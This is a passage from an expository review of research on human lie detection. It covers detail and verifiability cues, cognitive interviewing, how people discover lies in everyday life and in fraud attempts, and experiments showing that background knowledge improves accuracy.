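Ignoring other cues could help because weak cues dilute a strong one. Suppose detail separates lies from truths with a d of 0.96, which allows 68 percent accuracy at best. A judge then adds three worthless cues, such as eye contact, and weights all four equally. If the cues are independent, the average difference between lies and truths stays the same, but the spread of the combined scores doubles, because it grows with the square root of the number of cues. The effective d falls to 0.48 and the best accuracy to about 59 percent. A judge could avoid this loss by giving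 the worthless cues no weight, but people rarely know the correct weights.

Many people do not know whether more detail suggests truth or lying. In the survey by Bogaard and colleagues, 35 percent thought liars give less detail, 37 percent thought they give more, and 27 percent expected no difference. Yet Hartwig and Bond found that in practice judges tend to distrust sparse statements, so the rule may help mainly by making people distrust them more consistently.

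The main experiments used 64 short alibis written by students. Half of the students truthfully described what they had done on campus in the past 15 minutes. The others had just acted out stealing an exam and invented an innocent account. In two experiments with 338 people recruited online, each judge read 16 of the alibis. Some rated how truthful each one was, on a scale from −100 to 100, and others rated how detailed it was or how easily someone could verify it. Those who rated truthfulness gave truths an average of 27 and lies 25, which is practically no difference. Those who rated detail gave truths an average of 37 and lies 15.

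To test how accurately these ratings could classify alibis, the researchers averaged all the ratings of each alibi, found the cut-off that best separated truths from lies in one experiment, and applied it to the other. They classified 65 to 67 percent of the alibis correctly using ratings of detail, 69 to 70 percent using ratings of verifiability, and 50 to 52 percent using direct ratings of truthfulness.

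These figures overstate what one person could do, because each average combined ratings from roughly 10 to 20 people. In two later experiments, individuals who judged by detail alone were 59 and 66 percent accurate. The test of the cut-off was also easy, because both experiments used the same 64 alibis.

A referee quoted in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* objected that the groups had answered different questions, because people who rate detail without knowing that some statements are lies are describing the statements, not detecting deception. The criticism is fair for the early experiments but applies less to later ones. Telling judges that some of the alibis were lies made almost no difference to their ratings of detail, and the experiments with individual verdicts required everyone to choose between true and false.

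The most impressive result came from live interviews with 44 students, who had either looked for a place to study or stolen an exam from a locked mailbox. The thieves learned enough about the innocent errand to invent a cover story, and everyone had ten minutes to prepare. An interviewer who did not know what the student had done then encouraged the student to talk for ten minutes and rated the account from 0 to 10. Accounts that scored six or more counted as true. The four interviewers correctly classified 91 percent of truth-tellers and 67 percent of liars, or 79 percent overall.

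If those rates held among 1,000 people of whom 100 were lying, interviewers would catch 67 liars and wrongly accuse 81 honest people. About 45 percent of their accusations would be correct, compared with 12 percent for judges of average ability. But with only 44 interviews, the true accuracy could be anywhere between about 65 and 90 percent from chance alone.

### Whether ignoring other cues is what helps

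Verschuere and colleagues gave transcripts of those interviews to new judges to test the value of using a single cue. One group rated only detail before deciding whether each statement was true. The other also rated three more cues, including emotion and unexpected complications. The single-cue group was more accurate in both experiments, with 58.9 percent correct against 54.3 in the first and 66.4 against 59.1 in the second. In the second experiment, however, only the single-cue group had the cut-off of six, so its advantage there may have come from ignoring the other cues or from having the cut-off.

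In *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025) separated these explanations in a replication with 549 people. Judges who rated only detail were 67.0 percent accurate if they had the cut-off and 62.4 percent accurate if they did not. Judges who rated several cues were 64.2 percent accurate.

Ignoring other cues therefore brought no benefit without the cut-off. Even with the cut-off, the advantage shrank from seven points to three. Zickfeld and Elbæk count that as a successful replication, but in their Bayesian analysis the data were only 1.23 times as likely if the rule helps as if it does not. The result is less damaging to the idea that rating detail helps, because all three groups rated detail and scored above 60 percent.

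### New judges and new liars

Most of the early evidence came from a few sets of statements. Four experiments used the 64 alibis, and several more drew on the 44 interviews. Testing new judges on the same statements shows that other people can apply the rule, but not that it works on other liars.

One early experiment did use different senders. Its 192 judges read German transcripts in which students described looking for a woman at a bus stop, though only half of the students had actually done so. Ratings of detail again separated truths from lies, while direct ratings of honesty did not. But detail was an unusually strong cue in these transcripts. When trained coders counted details, d was 0.96, about three times the average across studies. In 12 of the videotaped interviews that the researchers later used, d was 1.71.

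In *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024) tested whether the rule still works when judges can see the speaker. In their first experiment, 109 people judged 12 of the same interviews from transcripts or video. Those who used the rule were 60.9 percent accurate and unguided judges 52.6 percent, with no clear difference between the two formats.

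A second experiment, with 88 students, used clips chosen for the speakers' gaze. When liars and truth-tellers looked away equally often, judges using the rule were 83.5 percent accurate, against 57.1 percent for unguided judges. In the other clips, truth-tellers looked away 80 percent of the time and liars only 29 percent. Judges using the rule were then 59.5 percent accurate, hardly better than the 56.8 percent of unguided judges. A third experiment, with 144 people and much the same material, again found that misleading gaze could make the rule less accurate.

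Gaze may not be the whole explanation. In the clips with misleading gaze, the original interviewers had rated detail at 6.5 for the truths and 4.5 for the lies, compared with 7.0 and 3.0 in the other clips. This smaller gap made detail a weaker cue for judges following the rule. Misleading gaze also had almost no effect on unguided judges, who were free to rely on it. With only four truths and four lies in each set, Lob and colleagues could not separate the effect of gaze from these differences in detail.

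The rule was much weaker on a large collection of personal stories. Kleinberg and colleagues used 243 accounts of real events and 262 invented ones, whose writers had received only a short summary of someone else's experience. Direct ratings of honesty did not separate the two kinds. Ratings of detail did, but with a d of only 0.30, or about 56 percent accuracy. This collection has far more senders than the campus experiments, so it is better evidence of how the rule might do with unfamiliar liars, at least in writing.

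Judging detail appeared to fail in *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, a 2024 study of 217 Arabic speakers. Each watched one of two men describe an argument that ended with a damaged laptop. One man answered truthfully and the other held information back. About half of the observers also rated the account's detail from 1 to 10 and followed an instruction to treat a score of five or less as a sign of deception. According to the paper, 23 percent of these observers caught the deceptive man, compared with 43 percent of those without the instruction.

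Those percentages are unlikely to be detection rates. They represent 26 and 48 observers, or 74 in total, but the paper reports that only 51 observers caught the deceptive man. Exactly 74 called either man a liar, so the percentages seem to show how often each group said "lie" about anyone. If so, the instruction made observers more trusting, but the counts are consistent with anything from almost no fall in detection to a steep one.

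Even a steep fall would be weak evidence about the rule, because only one interviewee lied. Coders found 17 details about the incident in his account and 41 in the honest man's, yet observers rated his account 5.96 for detail on average, almost exactly the score at which the rule counts an account as true. Another liar might have averaged four, and most observers who followed the rule would have caught him. The researchers suggest that Arabic speakers may expect less detail from an honest person, but testing that would require many liars and a comparison group from another culture.

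### Counting details that someone could check

A liar needs details to sound convincing, but each one gives an investigator something to check. According to the verifiability approach, liars therefore avoid details that could expose them. A detail counts as verifiable if it involves an identifiable witness, or if a camera, bank card or phone could have recorded it.

Suppose the late employee says that while she waited, she bought coffee with her card and talked to a named colleague on the platform. Her supervisor can count two verifiable details. If the employee says only that she stood around and thought about work, the count is zero. The supervisor does not need to look at a bank statement or call the colleague, because the method relies on liars' reluctance to offer such details. But a bold liar who invents the card payment gets the same credit as an honest person unless the supervisor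 checks the claim.

*Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021), a meta-analysis by Verschuere, Bogaard and Meijer, found that truth-tellers gave more verifiable details than liars (d = 0.49 across 28 comparisons), which corresponds to about 60 percent accuracy at best. Palena and Caso (2021), in *The Verifiability Approach*, estimated a similar difference of 0.42 from 20 comparisons with 1,532 people. Neither analysis found a reliable difference in unverifiable details, so liars seem to leave out checkable information without adding uncheckable details to compensate.

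The effect is much stronger for alibis, where Lob and colleagues cite a d of 0.94, or about 68 percent accuracy. This helps explain the good results with students' accounts of their movements on campus. But *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements* also reports a smaller effect when people had an incentive to seem credible. This is a serious limitation because real suspects nearly always have one. Palena and Caso found that the effect depended on whether interviewers had warned people that they might check the details. Such a warning gives an honest person a reason to mention the card payment, but a liar may not have made one.

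### Questions that make lying harder

The verifiability approach already depends partly on what the interviewer says beforehand. The cognitive approach, developed by Aldert Vrij and colleagues, goes further and tries to widen the difference between liars and truth-tellers through the questions themselves. It has three techniques:

- **Extra mental load.** The supervisor asks the employee to describe her journey backwards, from the office door to her home. Someone inventing the journey has to keep the story consistent while reversing it.
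- **Encouragement to say more.** The interviewer asks for everything the person remembers, then nods and waits instead of moving to the next question. In the live interviews about the stolen exam, interviewers did this for up to ten minutes. A truth-teller should have more left to add.
- **Unexpected questions.** The supervisor asks where the employee was standing when the train stopped and what the people beside her were doing. A liar has probably prepared a reason for being late but not the layout of the carriage.

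Of these techniques, adding mental load has the weakest theoretical basis, because in the experiments that Köbis and colleagues pooled, it slowed truthful answers and narrowed the gap in response time between truths and lies. The other techniques can work without exhausting the liar, because an honest person has a memory to draw on.

Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017) pooled 14 studies that compared the cognitive approach directly with ordinary interviewing.

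| Average accuracy | Cognitive approach | Standard approach |
|---|---|---|
| Truths | 67% | 57% |
| Lies | 67% | 47% |
| All statements | 71% | 56% |

An improvement of 15 points would be far larger than the usual gain from training. But overall accuracy cannot be 71 percent if it is 67 percent for truths and 67 percent for lies, so the averages must come from partly different sets of results.

Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018), in *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the real advantage was much smaller. Their main objection was that Vrij and colleagues had combined studies in which people judged the statements with studies in which a statistical formula classified them. Overfitting can give a formula a high score even if no human observer has improved, so Levine and colleagues analysed the two kinds of study separately.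 They also objected that some of the data were unreliable and that some comparison groups had produced abnormal results, which matters because an unusually poor comparison group makes ordinary performance look like a gain.

A 2023 paper by Verschuere and colleagues gives a lower estimate of accuracy with the cognitive approach, at 60 percent, or 55 percent after correction for selective publication. These figures apparently come from a 2021 meta-analysis by Erik Mac Giolla and Timothy Luke. The corrected figure is only one percentage point above the 54 percent average for ordinary lie detection. It is uncertain because the correction depends on assumptions about unpublished studies, but even the uncorrected 60 percent is well below 71 percent.

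The two sides are partly measuring different things. Better questions could draw out more information that a formula might detect, without helping a person, who still has to notice it and weigh it correctly. A police officer needs the figure for human judges, for whom the evidence supports a gain of a few points at most.

### What a liar can prepare and a truth-teller can forget

All of these methods work only when an honest person has a specific event to describe and is willing and able to describe it. Verschuere and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested the detail rule only under those conditions. The rule helps little when the dispute is about what someone intended, or when an innocent person can say only that she did not take the money.

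Judges also lack a general standard for how much detail is enough. A cut-off of six worked well for the campus interviews, but in the stories that Kleinberg and colleagues used, true accounts averaged 6.7 and invented ones 6.2. Judges using the same cut-off would have accepted the average invented account as true.

A prepared liar can borrow the missing detail from a real event. The student who stole the exam could describe a visit she made to the same buildings the day before, including the people she met and the coffee she bought. She could say plenty when encouraged to continue, tell the story backwards and answer questions about the layout of a room. Only the date would be false, and counting or rating the details would not reveal that.

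Liars can also get help with a written statement. Kleinberg and colleagues told the language model GPT-4o that readers would treat detail as a sign of honesty, and asked it to rewrite the invented stories at about the same length. Judges rated the rewritten lies 6.9 for detail, the same as the truths, although the lies were about a third shorter. Accuracy fell to chance, and other readers found the new versions as realistic as the originals. Someone facing an interviewer would have to memorise the added details and cope with follow-up questions, which is harder but still possible with time to prepare.

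Honest people with poor memories face the opposite problem. The truth-tellers in the campus experiments described events from the previous half hour, but a witness questioned six months later may remember only that she went home, ate alone and watched television. She has few details to give, nobody to confirm her account and perhaps no payment record, and telling the evening backwards will make her account worse. Someone applying the detail rule would judge her to be lying. They would also overlook a small point in her favour, since truth-tellers admit to forgetting things slightly more often than liars do.

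## How people find out about lies in everyday life

Outside the laboratory, people seem to discover most lies through information that contradicts the liar's account. For example, a liar who moves a real visit to a different day can describe it in full, but a friend who saw her somewhere else at the claimed time could still expose her. The evidence on how people discover lies comes mainly from recall studies, in which researchers ask people to remember a lie and explain how they found out about it.

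### Lies that students remembered

Hee Sun Park, Timothy Levine and three colleagues published the best-known recall study in 2002. They asked 202 college students to think of a lie someone had told them, describe how they found out, and estimate how long it was before they "knew for sure". Most of the liars were friends, partners or relatives.

*In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) summarises the main results. Another person revealed the lie in 32 percent of cases, physical evidence did so in 18 percent, and the liar confessed without prompting in 8 percent. Other students noticed a conflict with something they already knew, pressed the liar into confessing, or relied on several sources at once. *How People Really Suspect and Discover Lies* (Novotny, Carr and colleagues) reports that only 2.4 percent relied solely on the liar's words or manner at the time. The figure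 is 11.3 percent if it includes students who combined behaviour with something else.

Students were usually slow to discover the lies. They detected 15 percent as they heard them, but took more than a day to discover 60 percent and more than a week to discover 40 percent. Judges in the standard experiment, by contrast, have to decide at once.

The wording of the questions probably exaggerated both results. Someone can suspect a lie immediately from a strained voice but know for sure only a week later, when they find a receipt. If asked how they found out for sure, they may mention the receipt rather than the voice and say that it took a week.

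### Suspecting a lie and discovering one

In 2018, Novotny and colleagues tested this by varying the question. They used Park's wording to ask 75 students how they had discovered a lie, and asked 83 others what had made them suspect one.

| Main source | Discovered a lie | Suspected a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Physical evidence | 37.3% | 19.3% |
| Another person | 36.0% | 7.2% |
| Confession | 14.7% | 1.2% |
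| Conflict with prior knowledge | 6.7% | 18.1% |
| The liar's behaviour | 1.3% | 43.4% |
| A combination | 4.0% | 10.8% |

Novotny and colleagues conclude that behaviour often makes people suspicious, and that they then confirm the lie with harder evidence. For example, the supervisor might notice the employee's raised pitch and then check the railway's records. On this view, Park and colleagues described only the last stage of discovering a lie.

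The experiment shows that behaviour matters more to suspicion than to discovery, but not that it is the main source of suspicion. Although behaviour was the largest single category, the four kinds of non-behavioural evidence together accounted for slightly more answers, at 46 percent. The two questions also differed in wording, as one asked about "events" and the other about "clues". A second experiment, with 142 students, varied these words separately, and they made no significant difference. Behaviour made up 38 percent of the sources students gave for suspicion and 14 percent of those they gave for discovery.

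Novotny and colleagues compare behaviour to seismology, which tells geologists where to drill without proving that oil is there. The comparison holds only if suspicious behaviour leads people to lies more often than chance would. When one statement in ten is a lie, only about 12 percent of an average judge's accusations are correct, so checking the statements a judge suspects would hardly find lies more often than checking statements at random. Friends may do better because they can notice when someone behaves unusually, as when a normally calm person blushes, but in laboratory experiments knowing the person helped only slightly.

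Masip and Sánchez re-examined these data in 2019 and combined the four recall studies then available. *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life* (Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, 2021) reports that 82 percent of the sources people gave were non-behavioural and 17 percent behavioural. It adds that non-behavioural information also plays a major part in making people suspicious.

### What people believe and what has worked for them

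In *New Approaches in Deception Detection II. Active Interviewing Strategies and Contextual Information*, Masip and Herrero describe an experiment that tested whether people who have caught lies through evidence recommend looking for evidence. They asked local police officers and members of the public how lies can be detected. After collecting the answers, they asked the same people to recall a lie and say how they had detected it. The officers answered the second question twice, once about a lie at work and once about a lie in their private lives.

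Police officers and the public both mentioned behaviour significantly more often than contextual information when stating their beliefs, but did the opposite when recalling a real lie. Contextual information here includes confessions, evidence, reports from other people and conflicts with prior knowledge. The officers' answers were similar for lies at work and at home. *Police Detection of Deception* (2015), the full report of the experiment, adds that officers named more signs of lying than the public did, and more often mentioned contradictions and active ways of checking. Despite their experience, the officers' beliefs still differed from what had worked for them. The worldwide belief that liars avert their gaze may survive in the same way, even among people who have never caught a lie by watching someone's eyes.

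However, the two questions also differed in scope, since the first was about lies in general and the second about a particular lie. People asked a general question are more likely to name signs that could apply to any liar, such as looking away, than evidence that exposes only one lie, such as a photograph or a sister's remark.

In *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, Sánchez and Masip (2020) tried to separate these explanations. They first asked 70 students, two-thirds of them in criminology, how lies can be detected. They then asked some students how they had detected one specific lie, others how they had detected several lies, and the rest how they generally detect lies in daily life. The table shows the percentage of each group that mentioned each kind of information at least once.

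| Second question | Behaviour: belief | Behaviour: experience | Context: belief | Context: experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specific lie (26 students) | 100% | 81% | 19% | 73% |
| Several lies (13 students) | 100% | 92% | 15% | 69% |
| Lies in general (31 students) | 100% | 94% | 13% | 55% |

Students in all three groups mentioned context far more often when describing how they had discovered lies than when saying how they believed lies could be detected, so the gap does not depend on asking about a single lie. The groups are not cleanly comparable, because the researchers moved 13 students who had answered a different question from the one they received. In the group that described one specific lie, 42 percent had named the polygraph or a similar measurement as a way to detect lies, but nobody had caught a lie with one.

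The results also partly contradict the earlier studies, because students still mentioned behaviour more than context when they described their experience. Those who described one specific lie gave an average of 3.1 behavioural signs and 1.8 pieces of contextual information.

Sánchez and Masip think the criminology students conscientiously listed everything that had made them suspicious as well as what had revealed the lie. One student described a friend who was vague about a visit to the doctor and kept changing the subject. The student asked the friend's sister, who said the friend was having tests for possible breast cancer, and the friend later admitted hiding this. The vagueness and changes of subject count as behaviour, but the student learned the truth from the sister and the confession.

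This explanation is plausible and fits the experiments by Novotny and colleagues, but it remains untested, because the researchers often could not tell which signs had aroused suspicion and which had confirmed it. They also point out that the question about lies in general closely resembled the question about beliefs, so students may have answered both similarly. That cannot explain the answers from the group that described one specific lie. The 81 percent in that group includes anyone who mentioned behaviour at all, so the closest figure from Park and colleagues is 11.3 percent, not 2.4, which makes the difference smaller but still large.

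### People who nearly fell for a fraud

Most of these participants were students describing lies by people they knew. In fraud, by contrast, the liar is usually a stranger and the target can lose money. Junger and colleagues surveyed 2,864 people from a random sample of households in the Netherlands about 11 types of mostly online fraud. They asked people who had escaped an attempted fraud to explain in their own words why they had not lost money.

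Of the 934 near-victims who gave usable answers, 69 percent recognised the attempt from what they knew about fraud, for example that a bank never asks for account details by text message. People could give several reasons, and 28 percent noticed a factual mistake, such as a message from a "child" to someone with no children, while 26 percent distrusted the approach. Personal knowledge mattered most when the fraudster posed as a friend or relative. In those cases 47 percent relied on it, including one person who wrote that their daughter would never ask for money through an app.

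The 69 percent overstates the role of background knowledge, because the researchers also counted spelling mistakes, poor style and foreign accents as fraud knowledge. Some of these are cues in the ordinary sense, but they show that the sender is not the bank rather than revealing the strain of lying. Still, the answers about banks' procedures, missing children and a daughter's habits are clear cases of people checking a message against what they already knew.

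Many near-victims recognised the fraud at once. Only 4 percent looked for information themselves and 5.5 percent contacted another person, such as the relative whom the fraudster was imitating. Judging from background knowledge can therefore be immediate when the person already has the relevant knowledge, although it can be slow, as in Park's study, when the evidence has yet to appear.

Among people who had escaped a fraud, about 15 percent of those who used knowledge to do so had fallen for another fraud in 2020, compared with 36 percent of those who did not mention knowledge. This is only an association between different incidents, and Junger and colleagues could not establish that the two groups had faced equally convincing frauds.

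Among 393 fraud victims in the same survey, 78 percent had noticed nothing wrong, even in hindsight. Their most common suggestion for preventing the fraud was to look for more information, such as reviews of the seller, but people seldom do this for an offer they do not yet doubt.

### What people cannot recall

Even a survey of victims misses anyone who never found out they were deceived. A person who gave money to a fake charity may still believe it was real. Recall studies have this problem with every kind of lie, so they describe how people discover lies, not how often they detect them.

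A diary study suggests that people miss most of the lies they are told. Over ten weeks, Sánchez, Masip and Herrero asked students to fill in an online form each time they discovered a lie. Twenty-five students reported 67 lies, and four others confirmed that they had discovered none, an average of about one lie per person every four weeks. Other research suggests that people tell one or two lies a day on average, though a few people tell most of the lies. If each of these 29 students heard just one lie a day, they discovered only about 3 percent of the lies they heard.

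Diaries also rely less on memory. Someone asked to recall any lie will probably choose an important or dramatic one, such as an affair that came out after months. In the diaries, students discovered 43 percent of lies within ten minutes and only 21 percent after two or more days, so Park's figures may exaggerate the usual delay.

Students learned of 41 of the 67 lies before they had suspected anything, and 83 percent of the information that revealed those lies was non-behavioural. Behaviour could therefore have prompted a search for evidence in at most the other 26 cases. Students who suspected a lie described 23 attempts to get contextual information, 14 attempts to observe or provoke revealing behaviour, and 7 attempts that coders could not classify. When they named the most useful thing they had done, they chose contextual information 14 times and behaviour 4 times.

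Sánchez and colleagues argue that popular beliefs about lying cannot easily explain such answers, because those beliefs would lead people to say that the liar's behaviour gave the lie away. Hindsight could also exaggerate the role of behaviour, since a person who learns that a friend lied may "remember" that the friend seemed nervous.

Recall studies also under-represent lies detected from behaviour, because they over-represent lies that left evidence. Suppose a woman correctly concludes from her brother's voice that he is lying, but never gets proof. Asked to recall a lie she knows about, she will probably choose a different one that somebody confirmed. Recall studies therefore cannot show that people never read behaviour correctly.

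Reports of detected lies also leave out honest statements. Nobody counted how often a strained voice led to a pointless search, or a misleading photograph convinced someone that an honest partner had lied. If the partner never cleared up the mistake, the person who was misled could even report it as a detected lie. To compare how accurate people are when they use behavioural cues and when they use background information, researchers have to give judges background information about statements already known to be true or false.

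## Judging what is said against background knowledge: the content-in-context experiments

J. Pete Blair, Timothy Levine and Allison Shaw made this comparison in *Content in Context Improves Deception Detection Accuracy* (2010). Some judges saw only the senders, as in the standard experiment, while others also received background information about the situation. The judges came from five samples of students (26, 45, 51, 25 and 127 people) and one sample of 66 experts. On average, judges with background information were right 75 percent of the time, and those without it were right 57 percent of the time. Masip and Herrero give the averages for truths and lies separately.

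| What judges had | Accuracy for truths | Accuracy for lies |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 63% | 52% |
| Behaviour and background | 74% | 75% |

Training in cues usually improves accuracy only for lies, but background information improved it for both truths and lies. Judges without background information believed 63 percent of truths and 48 percent of lies, a gap of 15 points. Judges who had it believed 74 percent of truths and 25 percent of lies, a gap of 49 points.

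Judges with 75 percent accuracy would still make many false accusations where lies are rare. If 100 of 1,000 statements were lies, these judges would catch 75 of them and disbelieve 234 truths, so about 24 percent of their accusations would be correct, twice the figure for judges of average ability.

### One denial, two listeners

Suppose students take a ten-question quiz for a cash prize, and the person in charge leaves the answers on the desk and goes out of the room. A student who got six right says afterwards, "I didn't look. I just knew them." A stranger has no reason to doubt this, but the person who wrote the quiz knows that students who don't cheat usually get about two questions right, and so finds it hard to believe.

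If an honest student has a one-in-five chance on each question, only about 6 honest students in 1,000 will score six or more. Suppose one student in ten looks at the answers, and half of those who look score at least six. Among 1,000 students, about 50 who looked and 6 who didn't would reach that score. If all of them denied looking, about 90 percent of the denials would be lies. The quiz writer can work this out without seeing the students' faces or counting the details in their denials.

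The calculation assumes that all honest students are equally knowledgeable. If 5 percent of them were quiz enthusiasts who always scored six or more, there would be about as many honest high scorers as cheats, and about half of the high scorers' denials would be lies. A judge who learned that this student captained a quiz team should therefore become much less suspicious.

### Facts, norms and motives

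Background knowledge can directly contradict a statement. If the student says the answers came up in Tuesday's lecture, and the judge knows the lecture was cancelled, the explanation cannot be true. The student may have honestly confused Tuesday with Thursday, but the judge now has something specific to ask about.

More often, an account is possible but unusual for the situation, like the high quiz score. Blair and colleagues use the term "normative information" for knowledge of what usually happens, including a person's habits, physical laws and what people generally do. They also recognise revealing facts that fit neither description. In an example that Masip and Herrero repeat, money keeps disappearing from a company except when one employee is on holiday. The pattern does not contradict the employee's denial, and a colleague who steals only when there is someone else to blame would produce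 it too, but it gives an investigator good reason to look further.

People seem to give too little weight to how unusual a report is when judging whether it is a lie. In the experiments described in *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues*, people played a game in which they had to spot other players' lies and could also lie themselves. In one experiment, they correctly suspected an average of 5.4 of about 15 lies and wrongly suspected 6.7 truths, so about 44 percent of their suspicions were right. Players who gave more weight to how surprising a report was were better at telling lies from truths. Compared with an accurate statistical lie detector, players gave surprise too little weight and were swayed too much by whether they had lied themselves and whether they had lost. Games suit this kind of judgement because players can know the odds, whereas a supervisor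 who is told that a train stopped for forty minutes has only a rough idea of how often that happens.

A motive to lie is the third way in which background can help, and Bond, Howard and colleagues created an unusually powerful one for experiments published in 2013. They let people choose whether to lie or tell the truth, but told each person which choice would suit the researcher. Anyone who chose the other option had to stare at a clock on their lap for 15 minutes without looking away. Everyone did what suited the researcher, so the instructions revealed perfectly who would lie. Masip, who was one of the researchers, describes with Herrero how accurately three groups of judges classified the senders:

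| What judges saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The instructions only | 97% |
| Silent video of the sender only | 51% |
| Both | 76% |

Judges in the third group had all the information that made the first group almost perfect, but watching the senders as well lowered their accuracy by 21 points. Sánchez and colleagues note that this rules out the explanation that background helps merely by giving judges more information. Blair, Levine and Shaw compared behaviour alone with behaviour plus background, so their judges might also have done better without watching anyone.

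Real motives are much weaker evidence of lying. The late employee's supervisor had refused her request for the morning off, but most employees who are refused time off do not invent a train delay. Suppose one person in ten is lying, and 90 percent of liars and 30 percent of honest people have an apparent motive to lie. Then only 25 percent of the people with an apparent motive are lying.

### Why outside facts are more useful than a consistent story

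A statement can be consistent in two ways. Correspondence is agreement between the statement and facts the judge knows from other sources. Coherence is agreement within one person's account or between several people's accounts. *Veracity is in the eye of the beholder* uses the term "consistency heuristic" for the belief that consistency shows honesty and inconsistency shows deception. Researchers have studied this belief for both kinds of consistency.

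Coherence is a poor guide partly because a liar controls the story. The quiz student can prepare a short account and repeat it word for word, while an honest student may remember something new and correct an earlier answer. Neither student controls outside facts such as the lecture timetable, and a liar can make a story fit those facts only by knowing them. Interviewers sometimes hold evidence back for this reason.

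In 2018, Blair, Reimer and Levine concluded from earlier research that correspondence is generally useful for detecting deception, but coherence is not. They ran four experiments on how judges use correspondence. Judges paid close attention to conflicts between a suspect's statement and the facts. The effects of separate conflicts added up, so fewer judges believed guilty suspects as conflicts accumulated.

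The four experiments are better evidence that people use correspondence than that it is accurate. Honest people also make statements that conflict with the record, so the accuracy of correspondence depends on how much more often liars do so. Adding up conflicts that share a cause can also mislead a judge. If the supervisor's timetable is out of date, the employee's departure and arrival times will both seem wrong, but the two conflicts should count as only one piece of evidence.

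Coherence can become useful when the interviewer asks for something the liar has not prepared. Vrij and colleagues tested this in 2009 with 20 pairs of people who had eaten lunch together and 20 pairs who had committed a mock theft and had to claim they were at lunch. Each pair had ten minutes together before separate interviews. Lying and truthful pairs agreed equally well in their answers to predictable questions. But the lying pairs agreed less when asked where things were in the restaurant or in what order events had happened, and when each person sketched the room. Agreement between the sketches correctly classified 80 percent of innocent suspects and 75 percent of guilty ones.

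The same idea can work with one person. Leins and colleagues asked people to describe a place and draw it. Truth-tellers' drawings matched their descriptions better than liars' did. In two experiments, a statistical formula based on the match correctly classified 80 and 100 percent of truths and 70 and 77 percent of lies. Formulas can overfit small groups like these, so accuracy with new people would probably be lower. Even so, the results are a reason not to dismiss coherence altogether. In *The gap between reality and research* (2012), Blair, Levine and two colleagues had themselves recommended that police training move from demeanour towards both coherence and correspondence.

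### Judges who know the situation

Judges may not need specific facts about a case if they already know that kind of situation well. In *Explanations for Visual Cue Primacy in Judgments of Honesty and Deceit*, Stiff and colleagues (1989) had undergraduates watch a recorded interview with an actress playing a college student and rate how truthful she was. Their first experiment tested whether watching a speaker distracts people from the words. The undergraduates relied on nonverbal cues but still followed what the actress said.

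The second experiment tested the situational familiarity hypothesis. Stiff and colleagues reasoned that people who know a situation can picture it and judge whether an account of it makes sense. When the situation was familiar, the undergraduates based their judgments mainly on what the actress said. Because she was playing a part, the experiments show which information people used rather than how well they could detect a real lie.

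*Listening, not watching* (Reinhard, Sporer and colleagues, 2011) reports four experiments on lie-detection accuracy. Judges who were familiar with the situation classified both truths and lies more accurately than judges who were not. A statistical analysis linked their higher accuracy to greater use of verbal content. According to Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015), college students improved from near chance to 69 percent accuracy when the interviews concerned matters on their own campus. That figure probably comes from the same research, although the article dates the study to 2001.

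These results help answer the objection that researchers can choose background facts that give the liar away, as in the experiments by Blair, Levine and Shaw. A student judging a story about the campus brings knowledge that no experimenter selected. For example, the student may know that the library café closes at four and notice when someone claims to have bought coffee there at five.

A later experiment complicates this explanation. In *Perceived Familiarity with a Judgmental Situation Improves Lie Detection Ability*, Reinhard, Sporer and Scharmach (2013) manipulated how familiar the situation seemed to the judges. The high-familiarity group was 21 percent more accurate than the low-familiarity group, for both truths and lies. (If this is a relative increase, it would raise accuracy from 54 to about 65 percent.) If only the feeling of familiarity differed, extra knowledge cannot explain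 the gain. The same researchers had proposed in *Situational Familiarity, Efficacy Expectations, and the Process of Credibility Attribution* (2012) that familiarity makes people more confident in their ability to judge, and therefore more willing to rely on what someone says. Part of the benefit of background knowledge may then come from listening more carefully.

### Is plausibility a cue?

Judging an account against background knowledge often means asking whether it is plausible, and researchers disagree about what to call this judgement. Research on cues has long included plausibility. Santarcangelo, Cribbie and Ebesu Hubbard (2004) describe a 1978 study by Kraut in which six of nine behavioural cues were related to deception, including four verbal cues, one of which was plausibility. DePaulo and colleagues included it in their 2003 meta-analysis, and Vrij and colleagues called it "a verbal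 cue worth examining" in the title of a 2020 paper.

Levine regards plausibility as a judgment of content. People can rate it on a scale, but their rating depends on what they know and can change as they learn more, even if the statement stays the same. Levine gives the example of an article that reports 36 percent accuracy in detecting lies. Anyone can see that this is poor, but someone who knows the research will also find it surprising, because it is three standard deviations below the average and few known mechanisms push accuracy below chance.

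If plausibility is a cue, the gains from background information are a success for research on verbal cues, and the claim that cues are nearly useless is too broad. If plausibility is a judgment of content, the gains support Levine's advice to ignore cues and investigate. The 75 percent figure is consistent with both classifications, so it can't settle the argument.

The dispute also affects how to interpret existing measurements. Hartwig and Bond found a correlation of only −.11 between plausibility and lying. That would be a fair estimate of how well plausibility can indicate lying if it were a fixed property of statements, like their length. But if plausibility depends on the judge, the correlation reflects what those raters happened to know, and the quiz writer could do much better. Researchers could test this by asking informed and uninformed people to rate the same statements. If Levine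 is right, the informed ratings should separate lies from truths clearly better. If both sets of ratings did equally well, plausibility would behave much like an ordinary cue.

Researchers also disagree about what "context" means. For Levine, it is what a listener needs to know to understand and test a statement. Markowitz, Hancock and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual considerations for deception production and detection in forensic interviews*, focus more on how the setting changes the way people lie. For example, some liars use more emotional language than truth-tellers when they fake an opinion on abortion, but not when they fake distress. Knowing the context in this sense could help a judge choose the right cue, but the judge would still have to read it.

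Nisin, Nahari and Goldsmith (2024), at the University of Haifa, use the word "context" in yet another way. In *Lies divorced from context*, they tested a measure called Context Embedded Perception. It compares perceptual details, such as hearing a bang, with contextual details that place them in time and space or explain what they mean, such as that the bang came from the kitchen just after midnight. Contextual details make a perception easier to verify, so liars should tend to leave them out. They present evidence that the proportion of contextual details is a feasible measure of deception. But someone can calculate that proportion without any background knowledge of the events described. It is therefore a cue on Levine's definition, and its success would not show that background knowledge helps.

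### How much the 75 percent can bear

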